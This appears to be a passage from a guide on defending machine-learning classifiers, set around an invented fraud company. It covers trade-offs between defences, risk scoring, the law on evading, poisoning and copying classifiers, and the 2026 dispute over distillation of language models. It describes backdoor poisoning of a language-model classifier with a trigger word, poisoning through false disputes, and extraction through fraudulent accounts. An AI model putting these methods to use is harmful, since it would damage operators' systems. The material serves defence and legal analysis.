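Only the clothing and face classifiers became clearly easier to copy than their undefended versions. The strongest defence also reduced the face classifier's accuracy to 66%. That classifier had probably begun to give nearly every photograph the same answer, which is trivial to copy. An operator has good reason to check for membership leakage after adversarial training, but less reason to expect the classifier to be easier to copy.

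### When private training stops a backdoor

Private training limits the influence of each record, so it might also limit poisoning. Waheed and colleagues tested this on a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative, built on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They inserted a nonsense word into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave every altered sentence the same label. The table shows how often the word then made the classifier give that label.

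| Planted sentences | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training looked like an excellent defence against backdoors when tested with 67 sentences, but useless when tested with 3,367. It lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points with ε = 8 and by nearly eight with ε = 1.

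The formal guarantee is too weak to explain the success against 67 sentences. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, k planted records can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^k. If the backdoor's success rate rises from 2% to 99%, its failure rate falls from 98% to 1%, a factor of 98, or about e^4.6. The guarantee therefore rules out such a rise only for four planted records or fewer. Protection against more records has been measured for only one attack, and a more careful attacker might overcome it. Earlier studies also disagree. One that Waheed and colleagues cite found that private models can be more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, and another credited the benefit to the cap on each record's contribution rather than to the noise.

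Private training lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan report that it widens the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented groups, and that a smaller ε widens it further. Accuracy falls most for rare kinds of record, because the classifier has few examples of them to learn from. For the fraud company, the rare records are the fraudulent payments. Suppose private training lowered overall accuracy by half a percentage point. Among 100,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, that would mean 500 more mistakes. If all 500 were missed frauds, they would make up half the fraud in the data. The same survey finds that private training can also make evasion easier, depending on the settings.

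Outlier removal has a similar drawback. It can leave the remaining records more exposed to membership inference, because the classifier memorises new outliers in place of the old ones. It also discards too many records from minorities.

### Predicting which defences conflict

A company that wants several defences can't test every combination. One simple rule is to treat two defences as compatible if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tested this rule on 30 pairs. The rule's balanced accuracy, which weights compatible and conflicting pairs equally, was 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

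Their own rule reached 86%. If the defences act at different stages, it predicts a conflict when the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. Many watermarks, for example, are backdoors that the owner plants, and adversarial and private training both tend to erase them. If the defences act at the same stage, the rule predicts a conflict whenever the second changes the whole model, because that may undo the first. The rule wrongly predicted that private training would erase a type of watermark that closely resembles ordinary data.

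The fraud company might most want to combine adversarial training and private training, but it would get least help with that pair. Both act during training, so the rule predicts a conflict, but Duddu, Zhang and Asokan did not test such pairs, and Waheed and colleagues' library can't yet run the two together. In other studies, combining them in the obvious way made classifiers worse on new data, while specially designed training programs achieved better compromises. A company that needs both should therefore test the finished classifier against both evasion and membership inference, rather than add up results from two classifiers with one defence each.

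### Scoring the risks

To decide what to fix first, an operator has to estimate how likely each attack is with the access attackers actually have, how much harm it would do, what it would cost the attacker, and what the fix would cost. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a method for the first two, with a little of the third. The owner of a system chooses one kind of attacker and answers a questionnaire, for instance about how easily that attacker could alter the training labels. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1. For an attack carried out entirely by computer, the risk score is then

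score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × harm

The program calculates feasibility by multiplying the answers relevant to the attack, taking the logarithm and rescaling the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. The success rate comes from published experiments on similar systems. Harm should rise with the number and severity of the consequences, but in the printed formula it falls, apparently because a "1 −" is missing.

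In one trial, the owners of a model that ranks product reviews assessed an attacker who posts reviews while posing as a buyer. Repeatedly rewriting a review until it ranked well scored highest, at 5.984, while copying the model scored 2.682. Shapira and colleagues then assumed that the owners had adopted adversarial training and that the rewriting attack now succeeded 30% of the time, so they multiplied its score by 0.3 to get 1.795. This understates the remaining risk, because the original score already included a success rate. If the attack had worked 80% of the time before, its score should have fallen to 0.3 / 0.8, or 38%, of the original. Shapira and colleagues also left the privacy scores unchanged, although adversarial training can increase membership leakage.

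The evidence for these scores is weaker than their three decimal places suggest. A language model extracted the success rates from research papers, and its average accuracy was 0.8 on the 50 records that the team checked. More than half of the papers concern images, so the scores for a payment classifier would often rely on success rates from quite different systems. Three experts rated the rankings 9 out of 10, but they had seen the rankings first. Feasibility is relative to the other attacks on the same system, so a 6 for one system doesn't mean the same as a 6 for another. The experts also pointed out that the questionnaire has no question about the number of queries.

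The next table applies the method to the fraud company and a merchant who works with fraudsters. The success rate for copying comes from measurements, and all other inputs are judgements made for this example. The calculations assume that the least feasible attack is impossible and that the program adds 0.001 before taking logarithms.

| Attack | Answers multiplied | Feasibility | Success rate | Harm | Score |
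|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion using a copy | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Copying from scores | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Poisoning through disputes | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Membership inference | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

According to the answers, copying is nearly four times as feasible as poisoning, but after rescaling, poisoning's feasibility is only a fifth lower. The ranking therefore depends mostly on success rates and harm. If poisoning succeeded 60% of the time instead of 40%, its score would be 4.3 and it would rank first. Nobody has measured that rate for this company, so a poisoning test is the most useful next step. Borrowed figures can mislead. If the program had used the 60% average accuracy of an attack on an image classifier as the success rate for membership inference, the score would have been 3.0, the same as for copying.

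### Comparing four fixes

The method doesn't account for the drawbacks of each fix, which often determine what to fix first. The table compares four fixes for the fraud company. The accuracy losses for neural networks come from two image classifiers that Duddu, Zhang and Asokan trained, with ε set to 1.4 and 2.9 for private training.

| Fix | What it protects | What it costs | What it leaves open |
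|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding scores | Raises the price of a copy from 1 cent to between 20 and 50 cents; blocks membership attacks that need probabilities | No accuracy; merchants can't choose their own threshold | Copying from labels, evasion, poisoning |
| Delaying retraining | Gives staff time to investigate disputes | More missed fraud of new kinds | Evasion, slow poisoning; copies stay useful for longer |
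| Private training | Limits membership inference, even with planted records | 4 to 6 percentage points for the networks; probably little for 21 parameters | Copying, evasion, poisoning with many cards |
| Adversarial training | Resists small changes to a payment | 4 to 7 percentage points for the networks; unknown for this model | Larger changes, mimicry, poisoning; may increase membership leakage |

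The company should probably start with the disputes, because even a few dozen false ones could matter. It could retrain every month but leave out the latest month's disputes until its staff have checked them. It would learn about new fraud a month late, but copies would go out of date as quickly as before. This approach would be better than delaying every update. Under a cap of 1,000 queries a day, copying a small neural network from labels takes more than three months, so monthly retraining would defeat that attack, but retraining every four months would leave time for it.

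Hiding the scores would do little to protect the logistic model but more to protect a neural network, where it can multiply the number of queries an attacker needs by 20 or more. FRAME handles this badly because, when an owner reports that users see only decisions, it sets the risk from every score-based attack to zero and rates label-based copying separately, without accounting for the extra queries needed.

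The company can postpone private training while the model has so few parameters, unless the data are unusually sensitive. If it does adopt private training, it could count all of a customer's payments as one record, which would also limit how much one person's disputes can change the classifier.

Adversarial training comes last because it might reduce accuracy. The loss could be much smaller for a linear model, so the company should measure it before ruling the defence out. This order is a judgement about an invented company. A face recognition service that strangers try to fool every day, and whose training data come from a trusted source, might reasonably reverse the order.

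### Signs of a poor assessment

An assessment based on a single attack is suspect, particularly if the attack is weak. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) showed that simple improvements to existing membership attacks made several published defences look much less effective. It is better to run several versions of an attack and report the most damaging result, as Duddu, Zhang and Asokan did with an evasion attack on each classifier.

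Average results are another warning sign. The 2020 study found that they can severely understate the risk to individuals, and proposed scoring each record instead. An average over all payments would also hide how private training affects fraud detection. A report should give separate results for each class and for the most exposed records.

Many assessments also leave out attackers who know about the defence. Waheed and colleagues tested a filter that deletes out-of-place words from sentences, and it cut the success of their backdoor to about 8% regardless of how many sentences they had planted. But their trigger was a nonsense word, which is the kind of word the filter is designed to delete. An attacker who knew about the filter would choose an ordinary word or phrase, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against them.

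Finally, a report may test each defence alone and only against the attack it was designed to stop. Before accepting such a report, the fraud company should ask for another round of copying, evasion, membership and poisoning tests on the classifier it plans to release, with every defence switched on. These tests should use several amounts of planted data and include an undefended classifier for comparison.

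## Checking whether misleading or copying a classifier is unlawful

A tester hired by the fraud-detection company can lawfully copy, poison or evade its classifier, because the company has agreed to the attacks. A stranger who does the same might commit a crime, break a contract or do nothing unlawful, depending on the act and the country. Courts have decided very few cases about attacks on classifiers, so whether an attack is lawful usually depends on older laws on hacking, fraud and trade secrets.

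### Altered inputs and the US hacking statute

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, has two relevant prohibitions. The access prohibition, section 1030(a)(2)(C), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and so obtains information. The damage prohibition, section 1030(a)(5)(A), covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Both prohibitions apply to "protected computers", which include almost any device connected to the internet.

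Calo and colleagues applied these rules to hypothetical cases. In one, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars mistake them for speed limit signs, and a collision injures someone. A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted information from the sign to the car's computer. Courts have interpreted the statute broadly before when public safety was at risk. In *United States v. Mitra*, they treated a radio signal that jammed police communications as a transmission. The defense could answer that the founder bypassed no security, and that the car's detector was undamaged and worked as designed.

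In another case, a shoplifter wears make-up that makes a shop's face recognition system take her for someone else, but she still looks like herself to the staff. The arguments on each side are the same as for the stop sign. Calo and colleagues worry that if a court convicted the founder, it would struggle to explain why the CFAA did not also cover a traveller who wore such make-up past airport cameras.

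The founder and the shoplifter have broken other laws. US states punish people who deface traffic signs, Britain's offence of causing danger to road users covers interfering with signs, and the shoplifter committed theft regardless of the make-up. The reach of the CFAA therefore matters most for people like the traveller, who have done nothing wrong except fool a classifier.

Legal scholars have also disagreed about altered inputs that cost somebody money. In 2018 *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* suggested that a forger who altered a cheque so that a bank's software read a higher amount might violate the damage prohibition, because the bank lost money. Two years later, Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that altered inputs are unlikely to violate it, because a wrong answer deletes or corrupts nothing and leaves the system as usable as before. The later view fits the statute better,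 since the CFAA defines financial loss separately from damage. A prosecutor could still argue that a wrong label impairs the integrity of information.

### Poisoning as damage

Poisoning fits the damage prohibition more easily, because it changes the classifier itself. Calo and colleagues imagine a lender that invites internet users to rate how risky various behaviours are. Teenagers submit thousands of skateboarding pictures and rate them all as cautious. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults. The teenagers probably violated the CFAA on Siva Kumar and colleagues' reading, because they impaired the model's integrity.

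Calo and colleagues are less sure, because the teenagers did only what the lender had invited them to do. They compare the case with *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found that pressing buttons in a certain order made a poker machine declare him the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but would not apply the CFAA, because the gambler had not bypassed any security. The comparison is imperfect because *Kane* was about access, and a prosecutor in a poisoning case could rely on damage instead.

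In the fraud company's case, whether poisoning the classifier is unlawful depends largely on whether the planted records are true. A cardholder who disputes a genuine payment lies to a bank to get a refund, which is fraud regardless of the effect on the classifier. But if a fraudster poisons the classifier with genuine payments that he leaves undisputed, every record is true, and a prosecutor would have to prove that he intended the payments to damage the classifier.

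British law deals with such cases more directly. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The court held that a company that accepts email does not consent to messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a company that provides a feedback button does not consent to mass false reports.

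The table gives Siva Kumar and colleagues' conclusions for an attacker who is a legitimate user of a paid service. At the time, appeals courts disagreed about the access prohibition. On the broad reading, users exceeded their access if they had an improper purpose, such as one the terms of service ruled out. On the narrow reading, they exceeded it only if they got past a technical barrier.

| Attack | Access, narrow reading | Access, broad reading | Damage |
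|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an input | No | No | No |
| Copying, membership inference or model inversion | No | Possible | No |
| Making the model do a task it wasn't built for | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model as someone downloads it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting a bug in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What Van Buren changed

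The US Supreme Court settled most of this disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a number plate in return for money. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain that information, even if not for that purpose. People exceed their authorised access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases.

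A merchant entitled to see scores therefore doesn't violate the access prohibition just by using them to build a copy. The same is true of an employee in another of Calo and colleagues' examples, who is allowed to use a drug-dosing model and queries it to reconstruct patients' records. Most of the "possible" entries in the table's broad column no longer apply.

The Court did not decide whether a contract can put information off limits or only a technical barrier can. Later decisions have mostly favoured defendants. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that collecting data from public web pages is probably not access without authorisation. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), the Third Circuit rejected a claim against employees who had broken workplace computer policies but had not hacked anything.

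Someone who returns after a ban is in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures lacked authorisation when it continued to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. An attacker who opens new accounts under false names after the fraud company closed the old ones risks the same finding.

Private claimants also have to prove a qualifying harm, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA in a case about access to Ryanair's website, but the judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved a loss of that size. A fraud-detection company that has sold someone 21 queries for a cent would have the same difficulty proving its loss. It could meet the threshold more easily after a poisoning attack, by counting the cost of finding the planted records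 and restoring the classifier.

### Whether a machine can be deceived

Fraud carries heavy penalties and doesn't depend on access or damage. The traditional objection to applying it to misleading a classifier is that fraud requires a deceived mind, which a machine doesn't have. English judges took deceiving to mean making a person believe something false, so fooling a ticket machine did not count as deception. Prosecutors had to find a person who had relied on the lie, or charge a different offence such as theft.

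The UK Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, removed this obstacle. A person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain money or property or to cause someone else a loss, even if the attempt fails. Under section 2(5), it is enough to submit the representation to a system or device that responds to communications, with or without human intervention.

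A prosecutor still has to show that the altered input was a false representation. If a fraudster cuts a payment on a stolen card to $200 to get it approved, the amount is true, but using the card implies a right to use it, so he commits the offence whatever the amount. A person who wears a wig to match someone else's driving licence makes a false claim about who they are. If the author of a malicious file appends harmless code to it, a false representation is much harder to identify, and the Computer Misuse Act is a better basis for a charge. Wearing make-up only to avoid being tracked isn't fraud, because it brings no money or property.

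Germany made computer fraud a separate offence in 1986. Under section 263a of its Criminal Code, a person commits it if they seek an unlawful gain and cause a financial loss by influencing the result of data processing. They may do this through incorrect programming, incorrect data, unauthorised use of data or any other unauthorised influence on the processing. No one has to be deceived, and the wording describes an adversarial example or a poisoned training set well.

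In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied section 263a to a gambler who had emptied gaming machines using unlawfully obtained knowledge of their program. He pressed the buttons as any player might, much as Kane did in Nevada. A fraudster who tests payments on a surrogate and submits only the one that will pass is in a similar position, though a German court would also have to decide whether he obtained the surrogate unlawfully. But in 2013 a court in Hamm convicted a customer of theft rather than computer fraud after he scanned a newspaper's barcode at a self-service till to pay less for a magazine, because the till's wrong result had not itself transferred the magazine to him.

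US prosecutors can use the wire fraud statute, which punishes the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences. They must show that a falsehood could have influenced the decision, but not that anyone relied on it, so it matters less whether a machine can believe something. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* predicts that the forger with the altered cheque would face this charge as well as any under the CFAA. Prosecutors also charged the man who fooled ID.me's face recognition with wire fraud. For most profitable attacks on classifiers, fraud law is a safer basis for prosecution than hacking law.

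### Copyright in a copy

After Tramèr and colleagues copied models on commercial services in 2016, one of the companies replied that stealing software "violates intellectual property law". *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* points out that this assumes what the company would have to prove. US copyright protects a program's code as a literary work, but not what the program does. Someone who rebuilds a decision tree from its outputs writes new code that behaves the same way. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* notes that the copy may even have an entirely different architecture.

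A model's weights are no easier to protect. Guan, in a presentation published by DePaul University's law school, observes that weights and outputs usually don't count as original works. A program calculated the fraud company's 21 parameters from data, and nobody chose them creatively. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares learning from a model's outputs with reverse engineering, which copyright law has allowed because it protects expression rather than methods. An intruder who takes the model file itself, however, violates the CFAA by breaking in and may also be copying protected code.

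European law leads to a similar result. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), a company had studied how a rival's program behaved and written its own program to do the same. The Court of Justice of the EU held that copyright does not protect a program's functions. EU law also entitles a lawful user of a copy of a program to observe and test it, whatever the licence says. A customer who only sends queries over the internet may not have a "copy", so this right might not help someone who copies an online classifier.

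Copyright can matter more when an attacker reconstructs training data. It doesn't protect facts, such as the amount and time of a payment. The law might protect an original arrangement of facts, but *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* says reconstructed facts are unlikely to keep that arrangement. Copyright does protect photographs and recordings, but the rights to a face recogniser's training pictures often belong to the photographers, so the operator may have no right to sue.

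### Trade secrets and mass querying

A classifier's parameters can be a trade secret if they are valuable because they are secret and the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect that secrecy. Copying them is then a trade secret violation only if the attacker used improper means. US federal law counts misrepresentation as improper but expressly excludes reverse engineering. EU law likewise allows people to study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to.

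*Compulife Software v. Newman* is the most useful US case on taking secrets through a public service. Compulife let anyone request life-insurance quotes on a website. A person working for its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because the bot had collected far more than any human could have. In 2024 the court upheld a judgment for Compulife.

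This reasoning protects complicated classifiers better than simple ones. Copying a neural network can take far more queries than any human could send by hand. But a merchant can copy the logistic model with 21 payments, sent in an afternoon under his own name, and a court would find it hard to call that improper. An attacker who opens accounts under false names runs a greater legal risk, because the list of improper means includes misrepresentation.

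The company also has to show that it took precautions. If it returns precise scores to every customer, a defendant will argue that it gave the secret away. Rounding or hiding the scores does little to stop someone copying a linear model, but it could help the company in court.

### Contract terms

Because copyright and trade secrets leave these gaps, Monash Lens calls contract law "the real battleground". An operator can forbid customers by contract from copying its classifier and sue those who do. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ with the CFAA but succeeded with its user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment at the end of 2022.

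Siva Kumar and colleagues based their analysis on Google's terms for developers, which ban attempts to extract "source code". They thought a court might treat copying a model as such an attempt, but a surrogate contains parameters and no source code. A term that forbids training a model on the service's answers would prohibit copying more clearly.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. A merchant who breaks its contract with a fraud company owes damages, but someone who finds the copied classifier online never agreed to that contract. A shopper whose payment the classifier blocks usually has no contract with the fraud company either. In the United States, a court may also refuse to enforce a contract that would create a private form of copyright. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X Corp. against the data collector Bright Data partly for this reason.

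The operator needs evidence to enforce any of these rights. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* recommends designing systems so investigators can identify attackers. For a classifier, this means logging each query with its account, time and payment details.

### Inferring personal data

Data protection law gives rights to the people in the training data and imposes duties on the operator. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, information inferred about an identifiable person is personal data, even if it is wrong. An organisation that tests whether named patients were in a hospital's training data therefore needs a legal basis. If membership would reveal a disease, the stricter rules for health data apply. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that these rules also cover information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly.

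In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for de-identifying it. People testing how well the data is protected have a defence if they believe the test is in the public interest, intend no harm, and notify the regulator or the organisation, within 72 hours if feasible. Whether a trained classifier counts as de-identified data is unclear, but a tester loses little by meeting these conditions anyway.

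The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Some state laws apply, such as California's ban on re-identifying patients from de-identified medical records.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

In 2026, US companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models on a huge scale by distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Developers commonly distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute concerns large language models, but it has forced lawmakers to decide what is wrong with copying a model through its answers.

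Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on use from China. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, so a limit on each account would have done little. Anthropic linked the accounts by their internet addresses, payment methods and timing, and matched some of them to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

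The government responded in April. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on the 15th, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on the 23rd. The memorandum attributed "industrial-scale" campaigns mainly to entities in China. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains what each would do. NSTM-4 commits the administration to sharing information with companies, developing good defensive practice and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it imposes no penalties. H.R. 8283 would give the executive 180 days to identify those responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, and the president could freeze their property.

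Accounts differ on whether the full House has passed H.R. 8283. The official record for the spring shows approval only by a committee. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate of 28 May, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), describes the bill as the House Foreign Affairs Committee ordered it reported on 22 April. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the federal government to pass it. Votes on H.R. 8283 and the annual defence bill are easy to confuse because Congress may attach one to the other. The House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, but that was not a separate vote on H.R. 8283. The official histories of both bills give the current position.

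In July a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named the three companies Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies advised US companies to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

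In October, two members of the House proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bill would direct NIST to write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers. By mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 20 November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

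### The arguments for and against new penalties

The companies and their supporters argue that distillers get the results of expensive research for very little. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, said distillers spend 5% to 10% of what US companies spend. The companies also argue that a copy may keep a model's dangerous abilities without its safety measures. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out this concern for the industry. Anthropic adds that distillation undermines US limits on chip exports because it gives Chinese companies another way to catch up.

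Critics question how much distillation contributes to the copyist's model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to establish this before they restrict anything. An article in Just Security on the February disclosures concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves the model. The agencies' advisory doesn't settle this question, and some of its details can't be right. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

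In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but criticises it for defining extraction largely by violations of terms of service, which companies write themselves and change often. Maldonado recommends that the bill target account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, and protect academic research and security testing. Guan goes further and proposes legalising good-faith reverse engineering of publicly available outputs.

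Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the government of inconsistency. On 1 September the Justice Department told a court that OpenAI's training on copyrighted text was fair use. Eight days later, the security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. This argument is strong against any claim that American companies own their models' outputs, but weaker against a complaint about fake accounts, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and doesn't excuse lying about one's identity.

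Several companies and agencies have described large campaigns, which is fairly good evidence that they took place. The case for treating every breach of a service's terms as theft is weak. Maldonado's narrower definition would cover the conduct Anthropic described, but not a researcher who breaks a term while testing a model.

### What carries over to classifiers

These bills wouldn't help the fraud company much. H.R. 8283 targets foreign adversaries who extract technical features of closed American models, and the assessment it requires covers attacks on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. A New Jersey merchant who copies a fraud filter is outside its purpose. The argument about lost safety measures also doesn't apply, because a fraud classifier has no dangerous abilities for such measures to restrain.

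The ordinary legal claims apply in both cases. Copyright claims are weak, contract terms bind only customers, and the use of false identities strengthens a trade-secret claim. The main practical difference is scale. A campaign with thousands of accounts leaves a pattern that investigators can find, while a merchant who copies a logistic model leaves almost none.

The agencies' advice to alter answers for users suspected of copying is riskier for a classifier than for a language model. A slightly worse essay may harm nobody, but a deliberately wrong fraud score could lead an honest merchant to accept a stolen card or turn away a customer. A company that gave wrong scores on suspicion alone could face a claim from a merchant who had paid for accurate ones.

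### Research in good faith

The CFAA has no exception for research. Calo and colleagues feared that the mere threat of a lawsuit would stop researchers from testing real systems, so they called for an exemption. Siva Kumar and colleagues add that strict terms of service deter researchers far more than criminals, who don't care about them. Courts have given researchers some protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court found that academics who planned to break consumer websites' terms for a study would not commit a crime under the CFAA.

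In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harming anyone, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet isn't acting in good faith. The department can withdraw the policy, and companies can still sue and states can still bring charges under their own laws. Because the policy refers to security flaws, a study of whether a classifier discriminates may not qualify.

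US copyright law separately prohibits bypassing technical locks on protected works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. In October 2024, the Librarian renewed one for good-faith security research but refused a proposed exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The proposed exemption could not have removed the main obstacles to that research, which were terms of service and account closures.

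A tester can avoid most of these problems by getting written permission that names the systems, accounts, dates and kinds of attack. The fraud company can give permission for its own servers but not for a cloud provider's or a bank's. Without permission, the safest approach is for testers to attack models they have trained in their own accounts, as Tramèr and colleagues did. The tester should still read the provider's terms, because owning a model does not give the tester permission to disrupt the service that runs it.

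### Deceiving a classifier to protect oneself

People also fool classifiers to protect their privacy or their work, and most of this is lawful. Anyone may wear unusual make-up or patterned glasses in the street. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of dissidents who could wear printed glasses to escape face recognition in a totalitarian state. Exceptions usually depend on the place. Germany forbids people at public demonstrations from dressing to prevent identification, and many countries ban covers that hide a number plate from cameras.

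Other tools alter pictures before anyone collects them. Fawkes, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, makes small changes to a person's photographs so that a face recogniser trained on them learns the wrong features. Glaze and Nightshade, from the same university, are for artists whose work AI companies collect without permission. Glaze hides an artist's style from a model, and Nightshade is meant to damage models trained on the altered pictures.

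Nightshade is designed for poisoning, but an artist who uses it has a better defence than the skateboarding teenagers. She publishes her own picture on her own website and sends nothing to the AI company, which chooses to take it. A prosecutor would have to argue that she transmitted the picture to the company's computers and intended to damage them. Intent is easier to prove with a tool advertised as causing damage than with Fawkes or Glaze, which are meant only to hide something. An artist who uploaded thousands of Nightshade pictures directly to a company's training system would have a weaker defence.

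These tools are less reliable than their users may hope. Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed in 2021 that a company can train its recogniser to identify people despite the alterations to their photographs, or wait for a better recogniser. The photographs are already public by then, and their owner can't alter them again. In 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, a program that detects pictures treated with Nightshade and removes much of the protection.

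Otherwise harmless deception can be a crime where a law protects a particular check. In the United States, splitting a cash deposit to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold is an offence even if the money was earned legally. Spammers may add harmless words to get past a filter, but US law forbids false sender information and misleading subject lines.

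## Checking what the law requires of the operator

When somebody fools, poisons or copies a classifier, both the attacker and the operator may have broken the law. The main EU rule on such attacks covers only some classifiers and will not apply before December 2027. In the United States, operators already face claims under general consumer-protection and injury law. Lenders in both places must also explain why they turn down applicants, and these explanations can make a classifier easier to copy.

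### Which classifiers Article 15 covers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies only to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists the first group by use, including systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or identify people remotely by their faces. The second group is AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, that an outside body must assess for safety.

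Several popular targets are in neither group. The entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the invented fraud company would probably have no obligations under Article 15. Annex III also leaves out face recognition that only confirms a claimed identity, the kind of check the man in wigs got past. It doesn't list spam filters or antivirus programs. A car's road-sign classifier may be high-risk, but most of the Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply directly to cars because they have their own safety legislation.

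The law covers a bank's loan classifier. Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own classifier is therefore a provider. A bank that buys one has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring how the system performs.

### What "appropriate" protection means

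The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems: data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must also address feedback loops. A loan classifier that learns only from approved loans has such a loop, because a wrongly refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

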